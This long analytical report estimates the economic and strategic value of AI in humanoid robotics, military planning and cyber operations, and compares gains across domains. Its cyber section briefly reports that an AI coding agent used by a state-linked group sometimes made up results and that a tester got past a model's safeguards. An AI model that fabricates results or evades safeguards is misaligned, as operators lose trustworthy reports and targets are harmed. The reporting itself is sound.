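Large orders are still mostly conditional. GXO, a logistics company, plans to use up to 1,000 Apptronik humanoids over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Samsung wants its factories to be fully or almost fully automated by 2030, with humanoids on the assembly lines, according to Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026). The research firm Gartner is more cautious and predicts that fewer than 20 companies will put humanoids into production use in factories and supply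 chains through 2028.

### What the market forecasts count

The best-known forecasts for humanoids are forecasts of sales.

| Forecaster | Amount | Year | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barclays | $200 billion | 2035 | The market for humanoids |
| Roland Berger, baseline | $300 billion | 2035 | Robot makers' yearly sales |
| Roland Berger, optimistic | $750 billion | 2035 | Robot makers' yearly sales |
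| Roland Berger, optimistic | $4 trillion | 2050 | Robot makers' yearly sales |
| Morgan Stanley (2025) | $5 trillion | 2050 | Sales, including supply chains, repair and maintenance |

Roland Berger expects an advanced robot to cost $20,000 to $30,000. At that price, $300 billion would buy 10 million to 15 million robots in a year. IDC expects yearly shipments to pass 750,000 by 2030. Shipments would then have to grow by about 68 per cent a year to reach 10 million by 2035.

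Even an accurate forecast of robot sales would not measure the economic gain. Suppose makers sell 10 million robots at $30,000 each, and the other costs, working hours and wages are the same as in the Digit example. At full human speed, the robots would save their users about $625 billion a year for five years. At half speed they would save about $140 billion a year, and at a third of human speed their users would lose money. The makers' revenue would be $300 billion in all three cases. Savings would be smaller in countries with lower wages, and for robots that only replace other machines. Adding sales of motors and sensors to robot sales would also count those parts twice, because the robot's price already includes them.

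In another projection, Barclays estimates that robots could fill up to 60 per cent of the gap that ageing will leave in China's workforce by 2035. This is closer to an economic measure, but to estimate the gain in output, an analyst would still need to know how much work each robot does and what it costs.

Banks and consultancies have a commercial interest in large forecasts. *Race to Infinite Labor* (Sparenblek, Dorsheimer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the investment bank William Blair, discloses that the bank does business, or seeks to, with companies it covers. Roland Berger advises manufacturers and suppliers, and its study recommends that they enter this market early. The data in these reports on parts and prices can still be useful, but the totals need an independent check.

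### Why progress elsewhere changes the value of robots

Barnett's model of remote and physical work gives physical work a weight of 66 per cent and assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. In this model, a 10 per cent rise in physical labour would add 6.4 per cent to output today. If remote labour were unlimited, only physical work would limit output, so the same rise would add the full 10 per cent. The economy would also be about 50 per cent larger by then, so the extra output for the United States would be worth about $4.8 trillion a year, compared with $2 trillion today.

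Physical work earns a smaller share of income if remote work can easily replace it. At an elasticity of substitution of 10 and with 100 times the remote labour, physical work earns 3 per cent of income, and 10 per cent more physical work adds 0.3 per cent to output. Someone who doubts that office automation alone can make the economy several times larger should expect robots to matter a great deal, because a low elasticity implies both.

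Better AI models could also make robots cheaper to train. Teaching a robot one complex manual task may take from several hundred to several thousand hours of demonstrations, according to Sparenblek and colleagues. Each hour cost about $118 in early 2026, down from $340 two years earlier. At 1,000 hours, one task costs $118,000, or about $12 per robot for a fleet of 10,000 but almost $8,000 per robot for a factory with 15. A model that could learn a new task from a few examples would remove most of that cost. The gain would be largest for small firms and unusual tasks, where conventional automation is rarely profitable.

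Robots could help research in turn by taking over laboratory tasks, which in Jones's model limit how much AI can speed up science.

### China's lead and its dependence on others

China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59 per cent of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026) reports 38,400 installations in the United States and 36,200 in Japan. But China has so many factory workers that it has fewer robots per worker than Germany or South Korea. The Robot Report counts 166 robots for every 10,000 factory workers in China, compared with 449 in Germany and 1,220 in South Korea.

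Chinese companies have also become major suppliers. Their share of robot installations in China rose from 30 per cent in 2020 to 57 per cent in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*, and was 55 per cent in 2025. They also make nearly all the humanoid robots sold worldwide. MERICS attributes this largely to the electric car industry, which uses similar batteries, sensors and motors. It reports that China controls 63 per cent of the key companies in the humanoid parts supply chain, and that firms such as Unitree can build robots at less than half the price of foreign rivals.

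China's government has made AI robots a priority in its 2026–2030 plan. A national fund is to invest 1 trillion yuan over 20 years in robotics and other new technologies, and some local governments pay up to 30 per cent of the cost of automation projects. Shanghai wants 8,000 humanoids on its production lines by 2028, according to City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors*. With this much public support, high shipments don't prove that the robots save their buyers money, but they give Chinese companies manufacturing experience and data from real workplaces, which may be worth more than the early sales.

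China still depends on foreign companies for the most advanced components. Most of its leading humanoid makers use products from the American company Nvidia, including the small Jetson computers that go inside robots and software for training them in simulation. MERICS notes that US export controls have not focused on such chips so far, but could change. One German and two Japanese companies make 90 per cent of the special ball screws that robots need for precise movement. Chinese companies also trail in general-purpose models for controlling robots, a field that Google DeepMind started.

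American humanoid makers depend on China just as heavily. They buy roughly 50 to 70 per cent of their actuators (the motor units that move a robot's joints) and related parts there, according to Sparenblek and colleagues. China also makes 93 per cent of the strongest permanent magnets, and each humanoid needs 2 to 3.5 kilograms of them.

In July 2026, the US communications regulator stopped approving new models of foreign-made mobile robots, although models it had already approved can stay on sale. IDC's *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026) estimates that if the rule stays in force, the American humanoid market will be 58 per cent smaller in 2030 than it would be without the rule. American makers can't fill the gap quickly, partly because they need Chinese parts. China probably loses much less, since it has a huge manufacturing base and other export markets,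 as DW reports. Each country could hurt the other's robot industry, but if China cut off motors and magnets, American production would stop at a much earlier stage of its growth.

### Robots that build robots

If robots could do all the work of making more robots, including mining, construction and power generation, the number of human workers would no longer limit physical output. If building one robot, with its share of the factories, mines and power stations, took one robot-year of work, robots that only built more robots would double in number every year. If half their work went into goods for people, their number would grow by half each year and double in about 20 months.

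*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes a realistic version of this calculation. It uses US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and assumes that AI can do all the work people do. A fully automated economy with 2017 production methods could then double its output in about a year, or in well under two years if construction time is included. These figures are for physical output, so they aren't comparable with GDP forecasts.

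The start would be slower, because few suitable robots exist and the machine tools to make them are scarce. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. That may be optimistic, since Sparenblek and colleagues report waits of several years for grid connections and transformers.

Raw materials are a weaker objection in the long run. Mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in its costs would do little to slow growth. Cheap oil would run out, and an economy that also gave up coal and gas would take closer to two years than one to double. Shortages of particular materials could still cause long delays early on. Ten million humanoids a year would need 20,000 to 35,000 tonnes of magnets, and the United States does not expect to make magnets on a large scale until the late 2020s.

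Expensive or short-lived robots would not stop the process either. Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely affect the growth rate, because they are a small part of what the economy has to build. Robot hands that wear out within a year would therefore do little to slow growth, though they are a serious problem for a warehouse deciding whether to rent a robot today.

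The assumption of full automation matters far more. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, because everyone could move to that task. If people still had to do half the tasks, output could only double. Robots are not yet close to building each other. A humanoid has 30 to 50 or more cables that must run through its moving joints, and cables are among the hardest things for a robot to handle because they bend unpredictably. City News Service reports that humanoids are at least eight years away from assembling a car's wiring.

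## Military planning and cyber operations

AI abilities in military planning and cyber operations are harder to value than a warehouse robot, whose worth analysts can work out from related wages and prices. Battle plans have no market price, and prevented cyberattacks do not appear in anyone's accounts, so analysts have to base their estimates on something else that does have a price. The three common methods can give estimates for the same ability that differ by a factor of several hundred.

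### Three ways to value an ability without a price

**Staff costs saved** are the hours of work that AI removes, multiplied by the cost of an hour. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a trial at the US Army's Command and General Staff College. Fourteen students took about five hours to do a mission analysis, the planning step in which a staff works out what its orders require and what it knows about the ground and the enemy. Two students with AI agents took two hours, including one hour setting up the agents. The first group therefore used about 70 hours of work, and the second used 4.

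If an hour of an officer's time costs $100, AI saves $6,600 on each analysis. A headquarters that does 50 analyses a year saves $330,000, and 60 headquarters save about $20 million, or 0.002 per cent of the roughly $1 trillion US defence budget. Better AI can't make this saving large, because planners are a small part of military spending. Replacing 10,000 full-time planners who each cost $200,000 a year would save $2 billion, or 0.2 per cent of the budget.

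**The cost of the same effect by other means** is what a commander would have to spend to get an equal result without AI. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley) quotes a captain who said his team used an AI tool in an experiment called MASH and completed five or six taskings in the time it had needed for one. To match that output without the tool, the Air Force would need four or five more teams. If a team costs $1 million a year, the tool is worth at most $5 million a year to that headquarters, and less if the commander wouldn't have paid that much for the extra taskings. The method fails when no amount of money can buy the effect. For example, if a team needs an hour to produce a plan, adding more teams won't produce one in ten minutes.

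Applying this method to a whole force shows why strategic value can far exceed staff costs. The aircraft, ships and soldiers in a plan cost far more than the people who wrote it. If better planning made a force costing $1 trillion a year as effective as one that cost 1 per cent more, the gain would be worth $10 billion a year, or 500 times the $20 million saved on staff. The gain would last only until rivals planned equally well.

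**The change in expected losses** suits abilities that prevent harm:

> yearly value = (chance × size of loss without AI) − (chance × size of loss with AI) − cost of the AI

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an IBM study in which breaches cost organisations over $2 million less if they made heavy use of security AI and automation. For a firm with a one-in-ten chance of a breach each year, that saving is worth over $200,000 a year before the cost of the tools. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of AI, since firms that buy such tools may also be better run in other ways.

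Wars are too rare for this method to work well. If a war would cost a country $5 trillion, cutting its yearly chance from 2.0 to 1.9 per cent would be worth $5 billion a year, but nobody can estimate the chance of war to a tenth of a percentage point. It is also unclear whether AI tools would raise or lower that chance, because tools that let one side strike sooner may give the other side a reason to strike first.

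An analyst shouldn't add the three results together, because a commander can use the hours AI saves to employ fewer planners or to write better plans, but not the same hours for both.

### The Air Force's experiments

The 1 per cent improvement in that example is hypothetical. Trials of AI planning are the best evidence on whether the true improvement is large, small or zero.

The US Air Force runs two-week experiments called DASH, in which software teams build planning tools and test them with serving personnel. The task in DASH 2, held in July 2025, was to choose the best available weapon for a target. People produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The tools were therefore about 400 times as fast per plan. Some of the tools' plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as picking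 the wrong sensor for the weather, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*.

The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reports that the AI tools were as accurate as people. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute checking each solution would need about five hours for a single problem.

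DASH 3, held in September 2025 with American, Canadian and British personnel, covered complete courses of action, which set out a sequence of moves with the supporting aircraft, fuel and timing. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own release, written by Henley, reports that the tools took under a minute and people took about 19 minutes. Evaluators judged 48 per cent of the human plans workable, against 97 per cent for the best tool. The release gives no figure for the other tools, so it compares the best software with typical people.

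Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately set problems outside the participants' normal training, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Everyone got about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people forgot or misremembered details under pressure. The company behind the best tool had cleaned and reformatted all of the data in advance, and none of the tools was ready for real use.

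Producing a course of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's planning model. If every step took equally long, making one instantaneous would shorten the process by less than 8 per cent. DASH 3 is good evidence that software can beat stressed people at an unfamiliar task with clean data, but much weaker evidence that it can beat an experienced staff doing its usual job.

### The Army's simulated battles

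The Army Research Laboratory went further and tested AI-generated plans in a computer game. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 excerpts from military doctrine and had it plan an attack across a river in a modified version of StarCraft II. They generated five plans with each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. A side gained 10 points for each enemy unit it destroyed and each of its own units that crossed a bridge. It lost 10 points for each of its own units that was destroyed or retreated.

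The plans beat those of earlier AI systems, which needed up to 112,000 practice battles. The best version scored 3.4 per cent less than a human expert, after a person twice told it how to improve. This feedback included specific tactical orders, such as which units should attack the enemy's aircraft, so the score partly reflects the person's own planning.

The AI's side also suffered more losses than the expert's. One likely reason is that the AI gave a single set of orders at the start, while the expert controlled the units throughout. The scoring hides some of these losses because destroying one enemy unit offsets losing a friendly one. COA-GPT has since moved into field experiments, and in July 2026 the U.S. Army included it in a large exercise in California. The Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration* (2026) says the aim is to cut planning from hours or days to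 seconds, but gives no results.

At the Command and General Staff College, the instructor and the student who wrote up the mission analysis trial rated the AI-assisted version 60 per cent equivalent to the 14 students' version. Most of the shortfall came from missing maps and diagrams. Excluding the slides that needed them, the rating was 90 per cent. The AI's written problem and mission statements were clearer than the students'. The agents ran on models of about GPT-4.1's level, so newer models can probably do better, especially at drawing.

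The college also let a model decide who won each turn of a wargame, as Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* describes. The results consistently favoured the friendly side when the staff described every friendly action in detail, and were more realistic when the instructions were shorter. In one turn, three friendly companies attacked more than five enemy companies and kept 75 per cent of their strength, while the enemy fell to 40 per cent. The staff found this too optimistic and reran the turn with weaker air and artillery support, and friendly strength fell to between 55 and 70 per cent.

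The reruns show that the model responded sensibly to changes in support. They don't establish the organisers' conclusion that its original answer was sound, because 75 per cent could still be far too high. The exercise was still useful because it revealed the staff's unstated assumption that air and artillery support would achieve little.

Planners do not always use AI tools when they have them. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, followed students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College through four exercises. The students used AI mostly in the early stages, and mostly for subjects outside their expertise. Later they tended to ask each other instead. The evidence comes from surveys and usage records, so it doesn't show whether the plans improved.

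### One brigade, two accounts

The most realistic test of AI in military planning took place in April 2026 at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division fought a live opposing force. Three of the brigade's staff officers, writing for the Modern War Institute, report that AI helped them produce three complete brigade orders in about 23 hours each. But Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* quotes the brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, as saying that language models don't really understand three-dimensional space and are therefore bad at developing courses of action.

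In these accounts, officers designed each operation themselves at a map. No tactical decisions depended on AI, but it saved a great deal of writing and sorting. In one case, after the operation was designed, the lead planner talked through it for 20 minutes while software transcribed the explanation, and half an hour later an AI tool had produced a first draft of the order in the Army's format. AI also extracted tasks and deadlines from the division's orders and processed over 25,000 reports from drones and other sources in ten days.

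Bell's verdict is also compatible with the DASH 3 result. The tools in DASH 3 mostly matched aircraft, weapons and timings supplied as structured data, whereas a brigade has to judge how a hill or a wood will affect an attack. However, the brigade didn't ask AI for courses of action during the exercise, so the exercise didn't test how well the models would have done.

Bell said battalions had their orders 72 hours ahead and used the time saved to rehearse and build more obstacles. Their defence then held against three simulated chemical attacks and an attempt to break through with robots.

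The AI output also contained dangerous mistakes, including wrong unit names, invented place markers and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught these mistakes by checking everything. The tools ran on a good, unclassified internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut.

### What the trials leave open

None of these trials measured AI planning against an enemy who was trying to exploit it. In COA-GPT's battles, the enemy defended fixed positions and flew a fixed patrol. The wargame's enemy followed its published doctrine. DASH evaluators judged whether plans were workable without testing them against an opponent. An opponent who knew how a planning tool ranked its options might learn to predict its plans or feed the tool misleading reports. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes Ohlund as saying that the newest DASH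 experiment focused on game theory and ambiguous problems, but reports no performance figures.

Faster planning may not win battles, because soldiers still march, refuel and dig at the same speed. Saving 18 minutes could decide whether an aircraft catches a moving missile launcher, but it makes little difference to a river crossing that takes two days to prepare. The Fort Polk exercise came closest to testing whether faster plans win battles, because the opposing force could react, but there was no similar brigade without AI for comparison.

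A convincing test would need many unscripted battles between staffs, some with AI and some without. If AI raised a side's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, detecting the difference reliably would take about 400 battles of each kind. Armies can't run that many field exercises, so the evidence would have to come from simulations, with much better simulated opponents than exist today. Until then, the 1 per cent gain worth $10 billion is a guess, and the trials are also consistent with no gain.

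### Claude Mythos Preview and the size of its lead

Cyber ability is easier to test, because a model either gains control of a simulated network or fails to. In April 2026, Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview with selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, which at first included only about 50 organisations. Launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

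Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. Getting from first entry to full control takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the April results. Woodward and Rogoyski report the July results, which come from a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

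| Model | Average steps completed | Complete successes in ten attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (April) | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | 17 | 1 |
| Leading American models (July) | 28.5 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

In April no other model had finished the test. Three months later a downloadable model could finish it occasionally, and the best American models finished it most of the time. The simulated network had no defenders, so the results apply to small, badly protected organisations and do not show what the models could do against a well-run bank or a defence ministry.

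Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test the ability to exploit known flaws. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months. Its advantage in finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 large organisations published serious flaws at a rate 262 per cent above their 2025 average, but they were also spending far more on the search, helped by up to $100 million of free use from Anthropic. In curl, a widely used program that earlier AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

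Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. If a team that costs $2 million a year would otherwise have done the testing, the second valuation method puts the value of the models' work at up to $2 million, minus the cost of running them. The testing used several companies' models, so only part of that value came from Mythos Preview.

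A head start has value only if defenders use it to fix flaws. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and fixing them, and in June it expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. If the partners could fix 1,000 flaws a month, they would need ten months to fix all 10,000 of theirs, and some would probably still be open when the rivals caught up.

Mythos Preview is already far behind Anthropic's November model, Mythos 5.2. It scored 29 per cent on a benchmark of complete cyber operations, while *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists 76 per cent for the newer model. The publicly available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model, but with safeguards that block risky requests. Organisations therefore now need to be vetted by Anthropic to access the strongest cyber abilities.

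### What a rise in attacks costs

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and it sometimes made up results, so its operators had to check them. A group's supply of skilled people previously limited how many attacks it could attempt. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that one full attempt at a simulated attack on a company, using a public model, cost about £65.

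The centre's head expects AI to reduce the time, effort and money that an attack takes, and thinks organisations that lack basic protections will suffer first. Woodward and Rogoyski expect serious incidents to become more frequent and larger as attackers depend less on skilled labour.

The cost of such a rise would depend heavily on rare disasters. Suppose a country suffers 500 ordinary breaches a year at $4 million each, and has a 2 per cent yearly chance of an attack that costs $100 billion. Each accounts for $2 billion of expected losses a year. If AI doubles the frequency of both, expected losses rise by $4 billion, but in most years the large attack will not happen and recorded losses will show only half of that increase. The International Monetary Fund found that the size of extreme cyber losses had quadrupled between 2017 and 2024, so records from earlier years understate the risk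 even before accounting for AI.

### Access that another state can withdraw

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

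*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The government's side said that a tester had got past Fable's safeguards and could use it as a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The government lifted the restrictions after 18 days. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the reversal as damaging to global safety and governance.

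Suppose access to the best models would halve the annual chance of the $100 billion attack in the earlier example, from 2 to 1 per cent. Access is worth $1 billion a year, and losing it for 18 days costs about $50 million if an attack is equally likely on any day. But an attacker who knows about the cut-off can choose those days. If an attack were ten times as likely as usual during the cut-off, the expected cost would be about $500 million. A country that depends on foreign models for its defence should therefore care more about whether an interruption could happen during a crisis than about how long interruptions last on average.

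Countries without access still benefit from those that have it. When a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in a common operating system, everyone who installs the update is safer, though a tax agency that runs its own old software isn't protected this way. Woodward and Rogoyski note that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as missing updates, so many governments can reduce their losses without any frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend negotiated guarantees of access, shared regional capacity and open models that a country can run on its own computers.

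Using this leverage also weakens it, because it pushes other countries towards alternatives. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own satellite navigation partly because the United States could deny them GPS. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that the June order will push some countries towards Chinese AI. China may not be a more reliable supplier. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) cites reports that Beijing is considering tighter export controls on its most advanced models. Neither government can switch off a model that a country has already downloaded, but either can withhold the next one, and at the current pace of progress a downloaded model falls behind within months.

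## Comparing the domains on one scale

Analysts usually express office gains as a share of GDP, research gains as points of annual growth, robot savings in dollars, and defence gains as staff costs or avoided losses. To rank the domains, they need a common scale. A simple choice is the extra output that AI of a stated ability would give the United States in a year, with GDP at about $32 trillion. The ability must be stated because a robot that works at half human speed can lose money on a job where a full-speed robot would save money.

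### One table for the United States

Each gain should be net of what the AI costs. If AI saves an office $100,000 of staff time but costs $30,000 to run and its output costs $10,000 to check, the gain is $60,000.

Double counting is harder to avoid because the domains overlap. Suppose a programmer at a drug laboratory earns $150,000 a year and AI saves a tenth of their time, worth $15,000. The programmer's job falls under office work, software and research, so an analyst who adds up those three domains counts the same saving three times, for a total of $45,000.

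Sales and savings can overlap too. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a US Federal Reserve note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), points out that AI's contribution may be spread across the sectors that buy it as an input. Suppose an insurer pays $20 for AI that saves it $50 of work, and the AI costs $15 to supply. The economy gains $35, which is the $50 saving minus the $15 supply cost. Adding the seller's $20 revenue to the buyer's $50 saving would give $70.

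The table shows how much the country spends on each domain and what it would gain from a net saving of 10 per cent.

| Domain | Yearly pool | Gain from a 10% saving | Share of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs people can't do from home | $10.4 trillion in pay | $1.04 trillion | 3.2% |
| Jobs people can do from home | $8.8 trillion in pay | $880 billion | 2.8% |
| Research and development | $1.3 trillion in spending | $130 billion | 0.4% |
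| All defence | $1 trillion in spending | $100 billion | 0.3% |
| Software | $640 billion of output | $64 billion | 0.2% |
| Military planning staff | $2 billion in pay | $0.2 billion | Under 0.001% |
| Cyberattacks | No reliable total | $10 billion per $100 billion of expected losses | 0.03% per $100 billion |

The two pay figures assume that labour receives 60 per cent of GDP and that 46 per cent of wages go to jobs people can do from home. The planning figure is for the 10,000 planners in the earlier example. The software figure uses a 2 per cent share of GDP from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. (This is Charles Jones of Stanford, not the Benjamin Jones who modelled AI in research.)

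The top two rows together cover everyone's pay, so a 10 per cent saving on all labour is worth $1.9 trillion, or 6 per cent of GDP. Most of the other rows are parts of those two, and adding them would count the same pay again, except where they include the cost of equipment and materials.

Research is worth more than its row shows if laboratories spend the savings on further research. Erdil and Barnett estimate that 10 per cent more R&D would eventually raise output by about 1.2 per cent, or $380 billion a year. That is about three times the direct saving of $130 billion, though it would take years to arrive. An analyst should count only one of these figures, because the larger one assumes that laboratories have spent the savings.

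### How the ranking changes with what AI can do

The table ranks domains by size, but AI can't yet save 10 per cent everywhere. Three levels of ability give three different rankings.

When AI gives **partial help to workers**, the gain is largest in office work. On the OECD's assumptions for highly exposed sectors, a 6 per cent saving is worth about $530 billion a year on $8.8 trillion of pay. The same saving on researchers' time, put back into research, would eventually add about $150 billion. Robots add almost nothing at this level, despite having the largest pool, because current humanoids usually cost more than the workers they would replace.

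**Full automation of computer work** is too large a change for Hulten's theorem. Jones and Tonetti give a formula for what happens when machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP:

> new output ÷ old output = [1 ÷ (1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.5, which makes the exponent 1, so automating software, with s at 0.02, raises output by only about 2 per cent. They put all cognitive labour at a third of GDP, so automating all of it raises output by 50 per cent. The $8.8 trillion in the table is 28 per cent of GDP, and automating that share raises output by 38 per cent.

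Research could catch up with office work at this level. If AI took over half of researchers' tasks, it would add up to 3.2 percentage points to annual growth. The full boost, if sustained for ten years, would make the economy 37 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been.

The gains from automating computer work and physical work depend on each other. With σ still at 0.5, automating only the jobs people can't do from home would raise output by 48 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for automating only computer work. The formula gives 150 per cent for automating both, which is more than the 86 per cent sum of the separate gains because each kind of work is a bottleneck when only the other is automated.

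| What AI can do | Office work | Research | Physical work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial help | 1.7% | 0.5%, eventually | About 0% |
| All computer work | 38% | Up to 37% after ten years | Limits further gains |
| All work, robots last | 38% | No reliable estimate | A further 112% |
| All work, robots first | A further 102% | No reliable estimate | 48% |

All gains are shares of today's GDP. The last two rows describe the same final economy, but the larger gain goes to whichever kind of work AI automates second. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether automating computer work or physical work contributes more to that final economy. A government can still ask which would add more next, and once AI does all computer work, robots would add more.

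These results leave out extra investment and assume that nobody changes jobs. They also depend heavily on the elasticity σ. Automating all work would raise output by 36 per cent if σ is 0.25, but nearly 16-fold if it is 0.75. Military planning ranks last by income in every case, whatever its strategic value.

### Why a large gain in one domain can add little

One reason is the Baumol effect, in which a fast-improving sector shrinks as a share of spending. Suppose a sector makes up 20 per cent of spending and becomes ten times as productive. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, total output rises by 34 per cent and the sector's share falls to about 7 per cent. A second tenfold improvement raises output by only 11 per cent.

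Something like this has already happened with computers. Jones and Tonetti report that a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. The share of business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3 per cent. Computing became so cheap that its share shrank even though people use far more of it. This supports an elasticity below 1, although the evidence comes from machines that did a narrower range of work than today's models.

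Jones and Tonetti treat the economy as a chain of tasks in which the weakest link limits output. Machines or people can do each task, and machines have improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth therefore comes mostly from shifting more tasks to machines. They estimate that American businesses would have had no TFP growth since 1950 if machines had taken over no new tasks in that time.

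They then project the same process forward, with automation also speeding up research. Growth keeps accelerating for at least 75 years, but output is only 4 per cent above its old trend by 2040 and 19 per cent above by 2060. If 5 per cent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

The slow start depends on how fast machines take over tasks, which Jones and Tonetti estimated by asking ChatGPT. ChatGPT's estimates were that 33 per cent of tasks were automated in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. At that pace, people would still do 14 per cent of tasks in 2040. If AI took over 10 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, people would do about 3 per cent. Jones and Tonetti let the rate rise gradually, but they fit it to past automation and call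 their numbers very preliminary. Their 4 per cent forecast is reasonable if AI spreads about as fast as earlier machines did, but too low if it spreads several times faster.

It also matters which tasks are left to people. In *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) distinguishes *bottleneck work*, which has to expand or become extremely expensive as the economy grows, from *accessory work*, which can stay fixed without holding growth back. His examples include energy, logistics, science and national security as possible bottlenecks, and crafts, live performance and fine dining as accessory work.

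In Jones and Tonetti's model every task is essential, so the last 5 per cent of tasks always limits output. In Restrepo's model, those tasks limit output only if some of them are bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include rewiring an old building and playing professional sport. An economy can grow without more footballers, but probably not without more electrical work. In Restrepo's model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, and output then grows as fast as computing power.

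That result concerns the distant future and assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power. Restrepo also accepts that nobody can be sure in advance which work will be a bottleneck. The distinction is still useful for ranking, because a small domain can deserve priority if other work can't expand without it. Electricity supply is a better candidate for such priority than most office tasks.

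### What the economy shows so far

US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 per cent in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). But much of AI's contribution to growth comes from building data centres rather than from using AI. Five large technology companies invested $412 billion in 2025, or 1.31 per cent of GDP, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026).

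This investment adds less to GDP than its headline size suggests, because GDP excludes imports. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* cites an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that data centres and related investment made up about 90 per cent of growth in the first half of 2025, but such estimates don't deduct imports. After deducting them, Soto and colleagues find that AI-related spending still contributed meaningfully from 2025 to early 2026, though the amount varied a lot between quarters.

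AI investment can also displace other projects. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, while businesses in some regions can't find construction workers. Without the AI boom, some of the workers building data centres would have built something else.

The gains from using AI are much harder to see. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the effects on productivity and jobs have been small. US productivity growth has picked up, but they think most of the increase began before generative AI spread. Their Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, was published in November, but they did most of the analysis in June, so it misses the latest models.

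Other economists had been more optimistic. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas changed his assessment in March after the official data were revised upward, which he took as a sign of gains from AI. Fortune (2026) quoted an economist who noted that output in information and communications had risen while employment there fell. Both patterns could have other causes. Mint points out that tighter immigration policy removed many workers from less productive sectors, which raises average output per worker even if no individual worker becomes more productive.

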